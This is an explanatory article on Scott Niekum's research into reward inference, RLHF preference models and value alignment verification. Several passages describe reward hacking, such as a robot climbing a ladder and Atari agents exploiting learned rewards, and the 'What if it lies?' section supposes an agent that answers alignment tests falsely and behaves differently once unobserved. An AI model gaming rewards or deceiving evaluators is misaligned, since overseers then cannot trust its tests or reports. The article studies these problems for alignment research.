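# Scott Niekum on reward learning as AI alignment

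## From robot learning to alignment: Niekum's career and the name of his lab

Scott Niekum is a professor of computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He studies how machines can learn what people want, either by watching them do a task or by asking them which of two results they prefer. His research group is the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab (SCALAR). Niekum now describes this work as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people actually have. Ten years ago he described it as robot learning, and much of the work has not changed since.

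According to his CV, Niekum earned a degree in computer science from Carnegie Mellon in 2005, with a second major in cognitive science, and then did a doctorate at UMass Amherst from 2009 to 2013. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, supervised him, and his dissertation was on robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. He joined the University of Texas at Austin in August 2015 and returned to UMass Amherst in September 2022.

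### Reward functions and the robot with the ladder

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error against a score. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action, and a policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward in total. Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, a talk whose slides exist in a version from fall 2019, writes the worth of a policy π as

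ρ(π) = E[R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + … + γ^L R_L]

Here R_t is the reward at step t, and E is the average over everything that may happen while the system follows π. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer's wishes enter this expression only through R, so a mistake in R directly affects the system's behaviour.

Niekum gave an example of such a mistake on National Public Radio at the end of May 2023, in an interview available from Michigan Public as *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*. He wants to teach a robot to jump, so he promises it a reward "for every inch you get off the ground". The robot fetches a ladder and climbs it, which by the formula above is a very good result, probably better than any jumping robot could achieve. The reward function is at fault because it rewards only height and leaves out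 everything else he cared about. He wanted the robot to jump, not to scratch anything with the ladder, and perhaps not to touch the ladder at all.

Adding a rule against ladders would not rule out chairs. Niekum's alternative is to stop writing the rule by hand and instead work out a reward function from what people do or judge, which is called reward inference or reward learning. He had already argued for this in *New Faculty Profile* (2017), where he told Hodges that even experts find it hard to write code for a good tennis swing, whereas a decent player can show the robot one.

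When the evidence is a set of demonstrations, the method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to behaviour, and IRL goes backwards. In the spring 2022 slides of *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, Niekum sets out the standard version, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation:

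R(s) = w · φ(s)

For a car, the features φ(s) might be whether it is on the road and whether it has hit anything, and the weights w give the importance of each. The weights stay the same from step to step, so they come out of the sum, and a policy's value is w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the average discounted total of each feature under the policy. The learner measures these totals in the demonstrations and looks for weights whose best policy reproduces them. If the totals match, the learner gets the same average reward as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are, so nobody has to write those weights down.

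Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrations, since it makes every policy equally good. Much of Niekum's work on guarantees is about how far anyone can trust a robot when the demonstrations don't determine the reward weights.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from choices instead. People pick the better of two outputs or two short stretches of behaviour. The system fits a reward function that would explain their choices, then trains a policy on it. Chatbot developers use the method widely. It needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how a person's choices depend on the reward function they have in mind. Niekum's more recent talks are about getting that assumption right.

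Anyone who compares a clip of a jump with a clip of the ladder will pick the jump, and the fitted reward function will then give ladders a lower reward. This works only if the data includes the ladder clip. With reward inference, the designer doesn't have to foresee every loophole in a written rule, but the data must cover the cases where those loopholes occur.

Niekum was interested in where reward functions come from well before he called his work alignment. His 2010 paper with Barto and Lee Spector, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, used an evolutionary search over programs to find the reward function. Human input came in with the demonstrations used in his doctoral work.

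### From PeARL to SCALAR

At Texas, Niekum directed the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL). He told Hodges he hoped to see a pilot programme within five years that would put robots into homes around Austin, where people could teach them by demonstration and the robots would call an expert when they got stuck. PeARL described its agenda on a page called *Research Questions*, which dates from between 2017 and 2020, judging by the students listed. The group asked how a robot could start from human demonstrations and then improve its understanding of the world by acting in it. It also asked how robots could learn from many kinds of noisy interactions and still offer "strong probabilistic guarantees of correctness and safety". Its examples included disposing of hazardous material and getting steadily better at clearing a dinner table while almost never colliding with or spilling anything.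 The page does not use the word "alignment".

Niekum's lab took its new name when he moved to Massachusetts. UMass Amherst's *CICS Announces the Hiring of Five New Faculty in 2022* (2022), dated 12 August, listed Niekum under "Machine Learning x Robotics" and identified him as the former director of PeARL, without mentioning alignment or SCALAR. He started in September. On 23 October he spoke at RL-CONFORM (2022), a workshop on reinforcement learning, control and human-robot interaction, and his speaker biography already listed him as director of SCALAR.

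The lab's agenda changed more slowly than its name. Niekum's older research page for SCALAR at UMass Amherst, from when he was still an associate professor, repeats the three PeARL questions nearly word for word, including the examples of the hazardous material and the dinner table. "Robots" has become "agents" in several places. The page adds one question, "How can we ensure that inferred objectives are well-aligned with human desires?" The stated goal is still a roboticist's, to get "robots and other learning agents" into the real world with "minimal expert intervention". The next sentence lists alignment as one of three things the lab's algorithms do: enforce safety constraints, provide performance guarantees, and align human and agent objectives.

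Niekum's current homepage at UMass Amherst keeps that sentence almost unchanged but puts a different goal above it. The aim is now to ensure that AI systems are "well-aligned with human objectives" and that people can deploy them safely. Alignment, previously listed as a means, is now part of the goal, which no longer mentions doing without experts. Among the fields he names alongside imitation learning and reinforcement learning, AI safety and human factors have replaced manipulation and human-robot interaction. The settings range "from large language models to robotics".

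The three tasks in that surviving sentence also explain the lab's name, since they match its three adjectives in order. "Safe" goes with the safety constraints, "Confident" with the performance guarantees, and "Aligned" with inferring people's objectives and making the agent's agree with them. The first two overlap more than the name suggests. In the 2019 slides Niekum proposed the definition "Safety = Correctness + Confidence", where correctness means meeting or exceeding some measure of performance and confidence means a probabilistic guarantee of correctness. On that definition a robot that has never yet spilled anything is not safe until someone can put a number on how likely it is to go on that way. "Learning + Robotics" keeps the old field in the title. (A scalar is also the mathematician's word for a single number, which is what a reward function returns.)

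One description did not fully replace the other. UMass Amherst's college directory entry, *Scott Niekum*, still listed him in July 2026 as director of PeARL, with the aim of bringing personal robots into homes and workplaces. Directory entries are often out of date, so this one is weak evidence about what the lab does now, but it shows how easily the same researcher fits either description.

### Talks, grants and papers

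Talk titles are easier to date than web pages. These are the main research talks in Niekum's CV, with repeated titles grouped.

| Date | Title | Audience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March and April 2013 | Semantically Grounded Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations | MIT, Carnegie Mellon |
| May to October 2014 | Online Bayesian Changepoint Detection for Articulated Motion Models | four universities |
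| November 2015, October 2016 | Discovering Structure in Robotics Tasks via Demonstrations and Active Learning | AAAI symposium, Northwestern |
| November 2017 | Efficient and Safe Learning from Demonstration | Army Research Lab |
| November 2018 to January 2021 | Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics | eleven venues |
| July 2021 | Quantifying Risk and Value Alignment of Policies | ICML workshop |
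| June and October 2022 | The Role of Guarantees in Value Alignment | RLDM conference, IROS workshop |
| February 2023 | Models of human preference for learning reward functions | San Francisco Alignment Workshop, at OpenAI |
| July 2023 | Models of Human Preference for AI Alignment | robotics conference workshop |

Niekum was using the word "safe" before it first appeared in these titles in 2017. A National Science Foundation project that he led from August 2016 aimed to develop "safe learning algorithms" with probabilistic guarantees on both a policy's expected reward and its correctness, according to its abstract in the grant database Grantome. His CAREER award, the foundation's main grant for young faculty, began in June 2018 under the title "Safe and Efficient Robot Learning from Demonstration in the Real World". Safety here was a robotics problem about machines that move near people.

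The word "alignment" first appears in July 2021, in one of two titles for a workshop talk by Niekum. The conference site lists the talk as *Scaling up Probabilistic Safe Learning* (2021), close to the title he had been using since 2018. The recording, dated 23 July, is titled *Quantifying Risk and Value Alignment of Policies* (2021). At the same conference, he and three co-authors published *Value Alignment Verification*, a paper on how to test whether an existing agent shares a person's values. So the new title reflected a new result and was not just a relabelling of old slides.

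Some of it was relabelling, though, as the two sets of slides show. In 2019 Niekum posed a problem called "Safe Imitation Learning", which was to find, without knowing the true reward function, a high-confidence lower bound on the ratio of the robot's performance to the human demonstrator's. In 2022 Niekum called the problem "Value Aligned Imitation Learning" and asked for an upper bound on the robot's policy loss, the difference between the demonstrator's performance and the robot's. Both bounds limit how far the robot can fall short of the demonstrator. The procedure is also the same. A flowchart that runs from expert demonstrations through a range of plausible reward functions to a calculation of policy losses was titled "(Active) Safe IRL Pipeline" in 2019 and reappears in 2022 under the new name. The later slides add faster methods for inferring rewards and a closing part on verification.

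Niekum's two talks of 2023 make it harder to believe that he fitted his vocabulary to his audience. At an alignment workshop at OpenAI, he spoke on models of preference "for learning reward functions". Five months later, he used the phrase "For AI Alignment" in a talk to roboticists. In July 2024 he helped organise a machine learning workshop called "Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment".

Niekum's CV, which runs to about spring 2024, lists 61 journal and full conference papers, and only one of them, the verification paper, has "alignment" in its title. None of the twelve grants does. But the subjects of his papers did shift. In 2021 he was still publishing on how robots model the motion of doors and drawers and control the stiffness of a grip. Of the seven papers from 2023 and 2024, four are about reward design or learning from human preferences, and none has robots or manipulation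 in its title.

The timing could equally mean that Niekum's questions had widened or that he had noticed other people using a new name for his old ones. He was wary of the term when he adopted it. In his abstract for RL-CONFORM, where he appeared as director of a lab with "Aligned" in its title, he called value alignment a "popular buzzword" whose technical meaning was often unclear, and asked whether, without guarantees, it was anything more than "a marketing strategy".

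## Checking what a system has learned: guarantees and a driver's test for AI

"Safety = Correctness + Confidence" treats safety as something to measure. Niekum's slides list five other meanings of a safe learning agent. A car is formally safe if a proof shows that it will never crash, assuming some model of the world is accurate. A trading agent is safe in the risk-sensitive sense if its likely losses stay under a limit, and an image classifier is robust if tampered data doesn't make it misclassify images. An advertising system could also be called safe if it improves with high probability at every update, and a walking robot if it tries new gaits without falling over. Niekum's definition is looser than formal safety because it tolerates failure at a stated rate. He uses it because formal verification needs a perfect model of the world, which a robot in a kitchen does not have.

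Checking here means testing what a system has learned about human aims, or putting a bound on it. Researchers who train language models on "verifiable rewards" use tasks where a program can mark the answer, such as a sum or a piece of code. Niekum works on problems where no such program exists.

### Bounding the loss without knowing the reward

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want to know its policy loss, which for a reward function R is

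loss(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

V\*(R) is the value of the best possible policy under R, and V(π, R) is the value of the robot's policy. But nobody knows the true R, and the demonstrations don't fully determine it.

Earlier bounds assumed the worst, taking whichever reward weights made the robot look most harmful. Brown and Niekum consider how likely each reward function is, given what the demonstrator did. They assume that a person in situation s picks action a with probability

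P(a | s, R) = exp(c · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c · Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the most reward obtainable after taking action a, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number c measures the demonstrator's reliability. When c is zero, the person acts at random, and when c is large, the person almost always chooses the best action. A random walk then collects a large sample of possible reward functions, visiting each one about in proportion to its probability. Doubling all the weights would double the loss without changing anyone's behaviour, so Brown and Niekum require the weights' absolute values to sum to 1.

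They compute the robot's loss under every sampled reward function, sort the losses, and find the value at risk, for example the loss that only 5% of the samples exceed. They then move a few places up the list because the number of samples is finite.

In an invented example, a household robot receives a penalty of f for each floor tile it crosses and r for each rug tile, with f + r = 1. Its owner once crossed two floor tiles to avoid one rug tile. If the owner never errs, r is at least 2f, so r lies between 2/3 and 1. The robot's policy crosses one rug tile when it could have gone around on four floor tiles. The policy's loss is r − 4f = 5r − 4, or zero if that is negative.

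If 100 sampled values of r are spread evenly over the range, the loss is zero for 40 of them, and at the average value of r it is only 0.17. But the 95th loss in the sorted list is 0.92, and for 95% confidence the formula uses the 99th, 0.98. With 1,000 samples it would use the 961st, and the bound would be 0.94. If the owner then crosses a rug tile to avoid ten floor tiles, r cannot exceed 10f, or about 0.91, and the bound from 100 samples falls to 0.53. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automate this last step by having the robot ask for the demonstrations that should most reduce its value at risk.

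In such a guarantee, the 5% reflects uncertainty about what the owner wants, and the 95% reflects only uncertainty about whether the computer drew enough samples. Neither accounts for the possibility that people don't choose the way the formula for P assumes.

Niekum claims in his slides a gain of "four orders of magnitude" in data efficiency. The figure comes from Brown and Niekum's tests on 200 random grid worlds, where an agent had to infer the penalty for crossing different kinds of terrain. From one demonstration, their 95% value-at-risk bound averaged 0.94. A bound that Syed and Schapire published in 2008 gave 142.59 from the same demonstration, and would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. Part of the gain comes from giving a weaker guarantee, since the older bound holds for any reward weights. The difference seems to matter little in these tests, where the new bound held in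 98% of trials and a stricter 99% version, which averaged 1.14, held in all of them.

Brown and Niekum ran a separate test in a driving simulator with a different baseline, a worst-case bound that compares how often the demonstrator and the policy encounter each feature. They gave both methods one demonstration of a car that changed lanes at random and never hit anything, then used each method to bound the loss of three policies.

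| Policy | Average collisions | Worst-case bound | Value-at-risk bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case method ranks the only safe driver last. Collisions are rare compared with being in a lane, so that driver's preference for the right lane looks like the biggest departure from the demonstration. The value-at-risk method gets the order right because it uses what the demonstrator did in each situation, and swerving round a car is hard to explain if collisions carry no penalty. The test is small, with only three hand-made policies, but it exposes a real failure in the worst-case baseline.

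The method's weak point is that someone has to choose c. When Brown and Niekum made 20% of the demonstrator's actions random, values of c up to 10 gave accurate bounds. At c = 50, the method treated the random actions as intentional, and the bounds often fell below the true loss. Brown and Niekum left the question of how to choose c to future work.

### From grid worlds to Atari

Niekum's slides label this method "Data efficient, intractable". For every reward function it samples, the method has to solve the whole task again to find Q. For an Atari game, one sample would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor, and the method needs thousands of samples.

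*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which trains a neural network to give a higher total reward to the better demonstration in each ranked pair. This is ordinary classification, so the network can be trained without playing the game. Even one ranked pair rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Because the network learns what makes one demonstration better than another, a policy trained on its reward can surpass every demonstration. With 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, it averaged 221 points, while the best demonstration scored 32.

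High scores did not always mean that the network had learned the right aim. In Q\*bert its reward tracked the true score poorly, yet the trained agent scored over 32,000, against 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration had shown. In Pong the network learned to reward long games with no clear winner, and in Hero the agent scored nothing.

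T-REX returns one reward function, with no indication of how far to trust it. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, added the missing uncertainty in a method they named Bayesian REX. They train the network first, then freeze everything except its last layer, so that the reward is again a weighted sum w · φ(s), this time of 64 learned features. The probability of the observed ranking of demonstrations i and j, with j the better, is then

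exp(β w · Φ_j) / (exp(β w · Φ_i) + exp(β w · Φ_j))

where Φ is a demonstration's total for each feature and β is the confidence in the rankings. The totals need computing only once. After that each new w costs a few multiplications, and a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. One further multiplication gives a policy's value under all of them.

The bound here is a lower bound on the reward itself, and the true value should fall below it in only 5% of cases. Brown and colleagues computed it for policies whose real game scores they knew, some of which are shown below. The do-nothing policy is a deliberate attempt to exploit the inferred reward by staying alive without playing.

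| Game and policy | Predicted average | 5% bound | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider, weakest trained policy | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 |
| Beam Rider, strongest trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, weakest trained policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, policy trained on the likeliest reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout, do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

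In Beam Rider the bound works as Niekum wants. Doing nothing has the highest predicted average of any policy, but the bound shows that it is a bad one. The bound works less well in Breakout, where it rates the idle policy slightly above one that scores points and gives the best-playing policy by far the lowest bound. Brown and colleagues suggest this likely happened because no demonstration had got far into the wall of bricks, so the data could not rule out that only the lower bricks should be hit. When they added one ranked run from each of the two misjudged policies, the bounds moved to 289.1 for the good player and −13.5 for the idle one.

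A low bound can mean that a policy is bad, or only that it is unlike anything in the data. Refusing both kinds of policy may be acceptable for a robot near a hospital bed, but it is a bigger drawback for anyone who hopes the system will do better than its teachers.

### A driver's test

The methods so far use demonstrations to assess how well a policy serves an uncertain human aim. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) instead ask whether the aims of an existing agent, perhaps from another developer, agree with a person's. They call an agent ε-value aligned if, from every starting situation, its policy loss under the person's reward function is at most ε. Exact alignment means ε = 0. They want a "driver's test", a short list of questions that would classify any agent as aligned or misaligned.

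Niekum's slides illustrate the idea with a car whose reward has two features, staying close to the speed limit and fuel efficiency. Each possible car is a point on a plane whose coordinates are the weights on these features, w₁ for speed and w₂ for fuel. Any preference between two trips cuts the plane in half. The scores that follow are invented. Suppose trip A scores 3 for speed and 1 for fuel, and trip B scores 1 and 2. A car that prefers A must have 3w₁ + w₂ > w₁ + 2w₂, or w₂ < 2w₁, and every car on the other side of that line fails. Suppose also that trip C scores 1 and 3, and trip D scores 2 and 1. Preferring C means w₂ > w₁/2. Cars with both preferences lie in a wedge where each weight is less than twice the other.

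As a third question, the tester might ask whether the car prefers a trip scoring 2 and 2 to one scoring 1 and 1. Every car in the wedge does, so the question is redundant and the tester drops it. Linear programming, a standard method for handling such inequalities, finds all the redundant questions.

An exact test has to draw its questions from the person's own best behaviour. In each situation, Brown and colleagues compare every action that is best under the person's reward with every action that isn't, and each comparison gives one inequality. If the agent's reward weights strictly satisfy all of them, then every policy that is best for the agent is also best for the person. The inequalities must be strict because an agent whose weights are all zero rates every action equally, so it would pass a non-strict test without preferring the right actions.

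Their main theorem covers a rational agent, which always takes an action with the highest value under its own reward function, when that reward is linear in features the agent shares with the person. The tester can then verify the agent exactly in any of four ways: reading its weights, which takes one query; sampling its reward, which takes at most k samples for k features; querying its estimates of long-run value; or asking for its preferences between stretches of behaviour. A second theorem gives a two-query test that covers every environment with the same situations and reward function, but the tester must be able to build arbitrary environments and obtain the agent's entire policy in each.

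In a small grid world with a goal, open ground and water, two preference questions were enough to verify any rational agent. In a driving simulator, the researchers did not assume that the person could write down a reward function, and instead built the test from the person's answers to preference questions. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one needed only six of the 100 questions asked. Accuracy fell to 72% in a pilot with real human answers.

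### What if it lies?

A student's public notes on Niekum's alignment course, *CS 690S* (2026), give a longer version of his formula under 25 March, "Guarantee = Metric + Confidence + Assumptions". The third term is a useful correction because the driver's test relies on strong assumptions. Brown and colleagues say the biggest is shared linear features, but they note that these features can be as complex as the output of a neural network, and that robots can learn to notice when a person's input doesn't fit the robots' existing features. They also expect a test on imperfect features to have some value as an approximation.

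The same page of notes includes the question "What if it lies?" The notes mix lecture content with the student's own thoughts, so the question may not be Niekum's. It matters because the proofs assume that the agent's answers accurately reflect the reward function it acts on. Suppose a car is rewarded only for speed and can work out that anyone who prefers trip C will pass. It could answer C, pass, and then drive only for speed. The assumption of rationality doesn't prevent this, because a false answer is rational if passing lets the car collect more of its own reward later. Using one short list of questions for every agent makes the problem worse, since the list is easy to memorize.

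Watching what an agent does instead of questioning it has limits. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the tester knows nothing else about the agent. A policy that acts at random will sometimes pick the right action every time the tester looks, and an agent that recognises the test could do so on purpose. A tester who could read the agent's reward weights directly would avoid this deception, but in a large neural network nobody knows which numbers, if any, are those weights. The driver's test can therefore check for unintended errors in what a system has learned, such as the ladder-climbing robot's, but not for deliberate deception by the agents that worry many alignment researchers most.

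### Building the check into training

Niekum's recent work moves the check into the training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), on which Niekum was one of two supervising authors, applies the idea to language models. The researchers fit two models to human choices, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and set aside some of the prompts. They train the language model on the rest, under a deliberately pessimistic limit on average cost. Then they run it on the unused prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

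They prove that the chance of returning an unsafe model is at most δ, a number the user picks. With δ set to 10%, they ran 30 trials on a small model and saw no failures. A method that failed exactly 10% of the time would also show no failures in about 4% of such experiments, so the result is only moderate support. The guarantee did not lower the quality of the answers. With GPT-4 as judge, the method's answers beat those of Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the guarantee, in 55% of comparisons for helpfulness and lost in 30%. For harmlessness, they won 46% and lost 29%.

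"Unsafe" has a narrow meaning in the proof. It means that the average cost, according to the cost model, is above the limit. An average can hide a few terrible answers, and the proof assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the data, which people trying to break a chatbot won't do. The cost model is also a single best fit to human choices, which the proof treats as the truth. Bayesian REX kept thousands of candidate reward functions precisely because the best fit might be wrong. Here the confidence covers the sampling of prompts and answers, and the doubt about what people want has dropped out of the calculation. (The acknowledgements expand SCALAR as "Safe, Correct, and Aligned", which swaps one half of Niekum's definition of safety for the other.)

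Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, return to the driver's test from another side. They train a policy to be easy to evaluate. Its objective is its expected reward minus a penalty,

J(π) − β · E[(V(s) − V̂(s))²]

where V(s) is the policy's true value from situation s, and V̂(s) is an evaluator's estimate based on how the policy behaves in a few short test scenarios. The coefficient β sets how much accuracy matters. With a fixed evaluator, the researchers prove that raising β can never raise the expected reward, because the policy may have to give up good behaviour that the evaluator can't predict. So they train the evaluator alongside the policy, which removes most of the cost.

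They compared this with ordinary training followed by standard methods of estimating a policy's value from logged data. On three simulated control tasks, the new policies earned as much reward as ordinary ones or slightly more. On a reaching task, the average error of the value estimates was 13.9, compared with 35.3 for the best standard method. On a running task, it was 4.2, compared with 5.3. On the third task, a four-legged walker, a standard method was slightly more accurate. The test scenarios added less than 1% to the number of interactions needed for training.

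All of this takes the reward function as given. A policy could pass with a precise estimate of how well it pursues the wrong aim, so getting the reward right is left to reward inference. The method is still relevant to the lying car. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that their penalty rewards a policy for behaving during the test in ways that reveal how it will behave afterwards, whereas Brown's driver's test has to assess whatever agent it is given. None of their experiments included a system that could tell the test from the road, so it is unknown whether the penalty would work on one.

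## Modelling how people form preferences

RLHF, like Brown and Niekum's bounds, is only as reliable as its assumptions about how people choose. Niekum and six other researchers held a workshop on this problem in July 2024. In the workshop announcement, *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, Kleine Buening, Sikchi and colleagues wrote that current approaches mostly rely on "highly questionable assumptions" about human feedback, for example that people decide rationally and that the population is homogeneous.

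W. Bradley Knox of the University of Texas at Austin, who leads much of Niekum's work on this subject, uses head gestures to illustrate the problem. In his slides, *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, an assistant offers to take someone's car for an oil change or their child swimming, and interprets a nod as yes and a shake of the head as no. In Bulgaria these gestures have the opposite meanings, so the same assistant would learn the opposite of what people want, however many replies it collected.

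Theory suggests that smaller misreadings can also be serious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Niekum's lab, reviews the results. Skalse and Abate (2022) showed that a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces a wrong reward function. Hong and colleagues (2023) showed that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward when actions vary continuously.

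### Partial return and regret

Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the two short stretches of behaviour, or segments, that a person compares. Most systems assume that the person adds up the rewards in each segment and tends to pick the larger sum, its partial return. Niekum's earlier T-REX made this assumption too. As a formula,

P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂))

where Σr(σ) is the partial return and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98.

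Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people look at regret instead, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best that could have been done:

P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

Knox and Stephane Hatgis-Kessell led this work as equal first authors, and Niekum was the fourth of six. When chance plays no part, the regret of a segment is

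regret(σ) = V\*(start) − (Σr(σ) + V\*(end))

V\*(s) is the most reward an agent could still collect from situation s. Regret therefore depends on both the rewards inside the segment and whether the segment left the agent in a better or worse situation.

The main example is a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and the aim is to reach a goal. Suppose two segments both start five steps from the goal, so V\*(start) is −5. In the first, the agent takes two steps away and ends seven steps from the goal. In the second, it takes two steps closer and ends three steps from it. Both partial returns are −2, so the usual formula gives each segment a 0.5 probability of being preferred. But the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the first segment and −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the second. The regret formula therefore gives the second segment a probability of 0.98, and most people would prefer it too.

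The usual model can also predict the opposite of what a person would choose. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding towards a brick wall and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The second car is penalised for the scrape and the first has not yet been penalised, so partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps, where Q\*(s, a) is the most reward obtainable, on average, after taking action a in state s. Buying a winning lottery ticket still has positive regret if it was a bad bet. The researchers suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how they are asked.

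### What unlimited data could reveal

Even a perfect description of how people choose might not be enough to recover what they want. Suppose someone follows a preference model exactly and compares every possible pair of segments infinitely often. The model is identifiable if every reward function that best fits these choices leads to the same set of best policies as the person's own reward function. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is always identifiable and that the partial-return model often isn't.

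The proof for regret starts from the fact that an optimal segment has zero regret and every other segment has more. The optimal segments can therefore be identified from the data, because no other segment is preferred to them more than half the time. Together, they contain every best action in every situation, which is enough to determine the best policies. Any reward function that reproduces the person's choices must make the same segments optimal.

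Partial return fails in several common settings. If we add 2 to every reward in the grid example, the reward for each step changes from -1 to 1. Both two-step segments gain 4, so the difference between them and every predicted choice stay the same. But an agent trained on the new rewards does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiments, where partial return performed "catastrophically poorly" without a workaround.

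Preferences based on partial return can also fail to show whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The agent should gamble if the prize is 11, because the gamble is then worth 0.5 on average, and refuse if the prize is 9, because it is then worth −0.5. A person who never makes mistakes and judges by partial return will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their choices can't distinguish the two. (If they sometimes err, the frequency of their errors reveals the sizes of the rewards.) If the same person judges by regret, they will always prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, whatever the gamble's outcome.

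When each segment is a single action, partial return also contains no information about the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count. This matters for chatbots, because people usually compare single responses.

Identifiability is a limited guarantee because it holds only if people follow the model, and only for the environment that the choices came from. The regret model also makes the demanding assumption that people can recognise optimal behaviour when they see it.

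### The delivery game

To find out which model describes real people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The subjects learned a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned an imaginary $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick road, while a coin added $1 and a roadblock took away $1. After practising, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed subjects who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

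They scored each model by its average prediction error on preferences it had not been fitted to. The error was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to giving people's actual answers probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret is clearly better but leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. A separate test supports the idea behind regret. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the segment that left the van better placed.

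The researchers then used each model to learn a reward function from the answers. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the data solely to help the partial return model, and without those extra pairs it did worse than driving at random.

This is good evidence about one small game with a known score. Knox and colleagues could compare the preference models only because they had taught participants the reward function. Outside a laboratory, nobody knows the reward function, so a bad prediction could come from a wrong preference model or a wrong guess about the person's aims.

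"The best that could have been done" may also have no single meaning. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, including Niekum, propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) that people's choices also depend on what they believe the agent can do. A short cut along a cliff edge may be the best route for a skilled driver and the worst for a clumsy one. Two people with the same aims could therefore disagree about the same segment if they hold different beliefs about the driver's skill.

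### Why the wrong model often works

If people choose by regret, the success of systems that assume partial return needs explaining. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that both formulas have the same shape. Each adds up some number g for every step and compares the totals. Under partial return, g is the reward. Under regret, g is the optimal advantage

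A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. A system that assumes partial return but learns from people who choose by regret will therefore learn something close to A\* and treat it as a reward.

This often does little harm. If the system learns A\* exactly, maximising its total gives the same best policies as the true reward. Training even becomes easier, because the system gets immediate feedback on whether each action was a mistake.

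Errors in the learned version cause the trouble. In the grid example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. Adding 1.5 to both would fit comparisons between segments of equal length just as well. An agent that maximises the total could pace back and forth forever, gaining 1.5 and losing 0.5 on each round trip. An agent that takes the highest-rated action at each step would still walk to the goal.

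Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids. The two ways of using the learned function performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those, they had correctly predicted the better one from whether the agent could gain by going round in circles. They reduced the problem by adding segments that continue past the end of the task, where the reward is zero. Their results soften the warnings from theory, because an incorrect preference model can still produce the right behaviour when its errors happen to preserve the ranking of actions.

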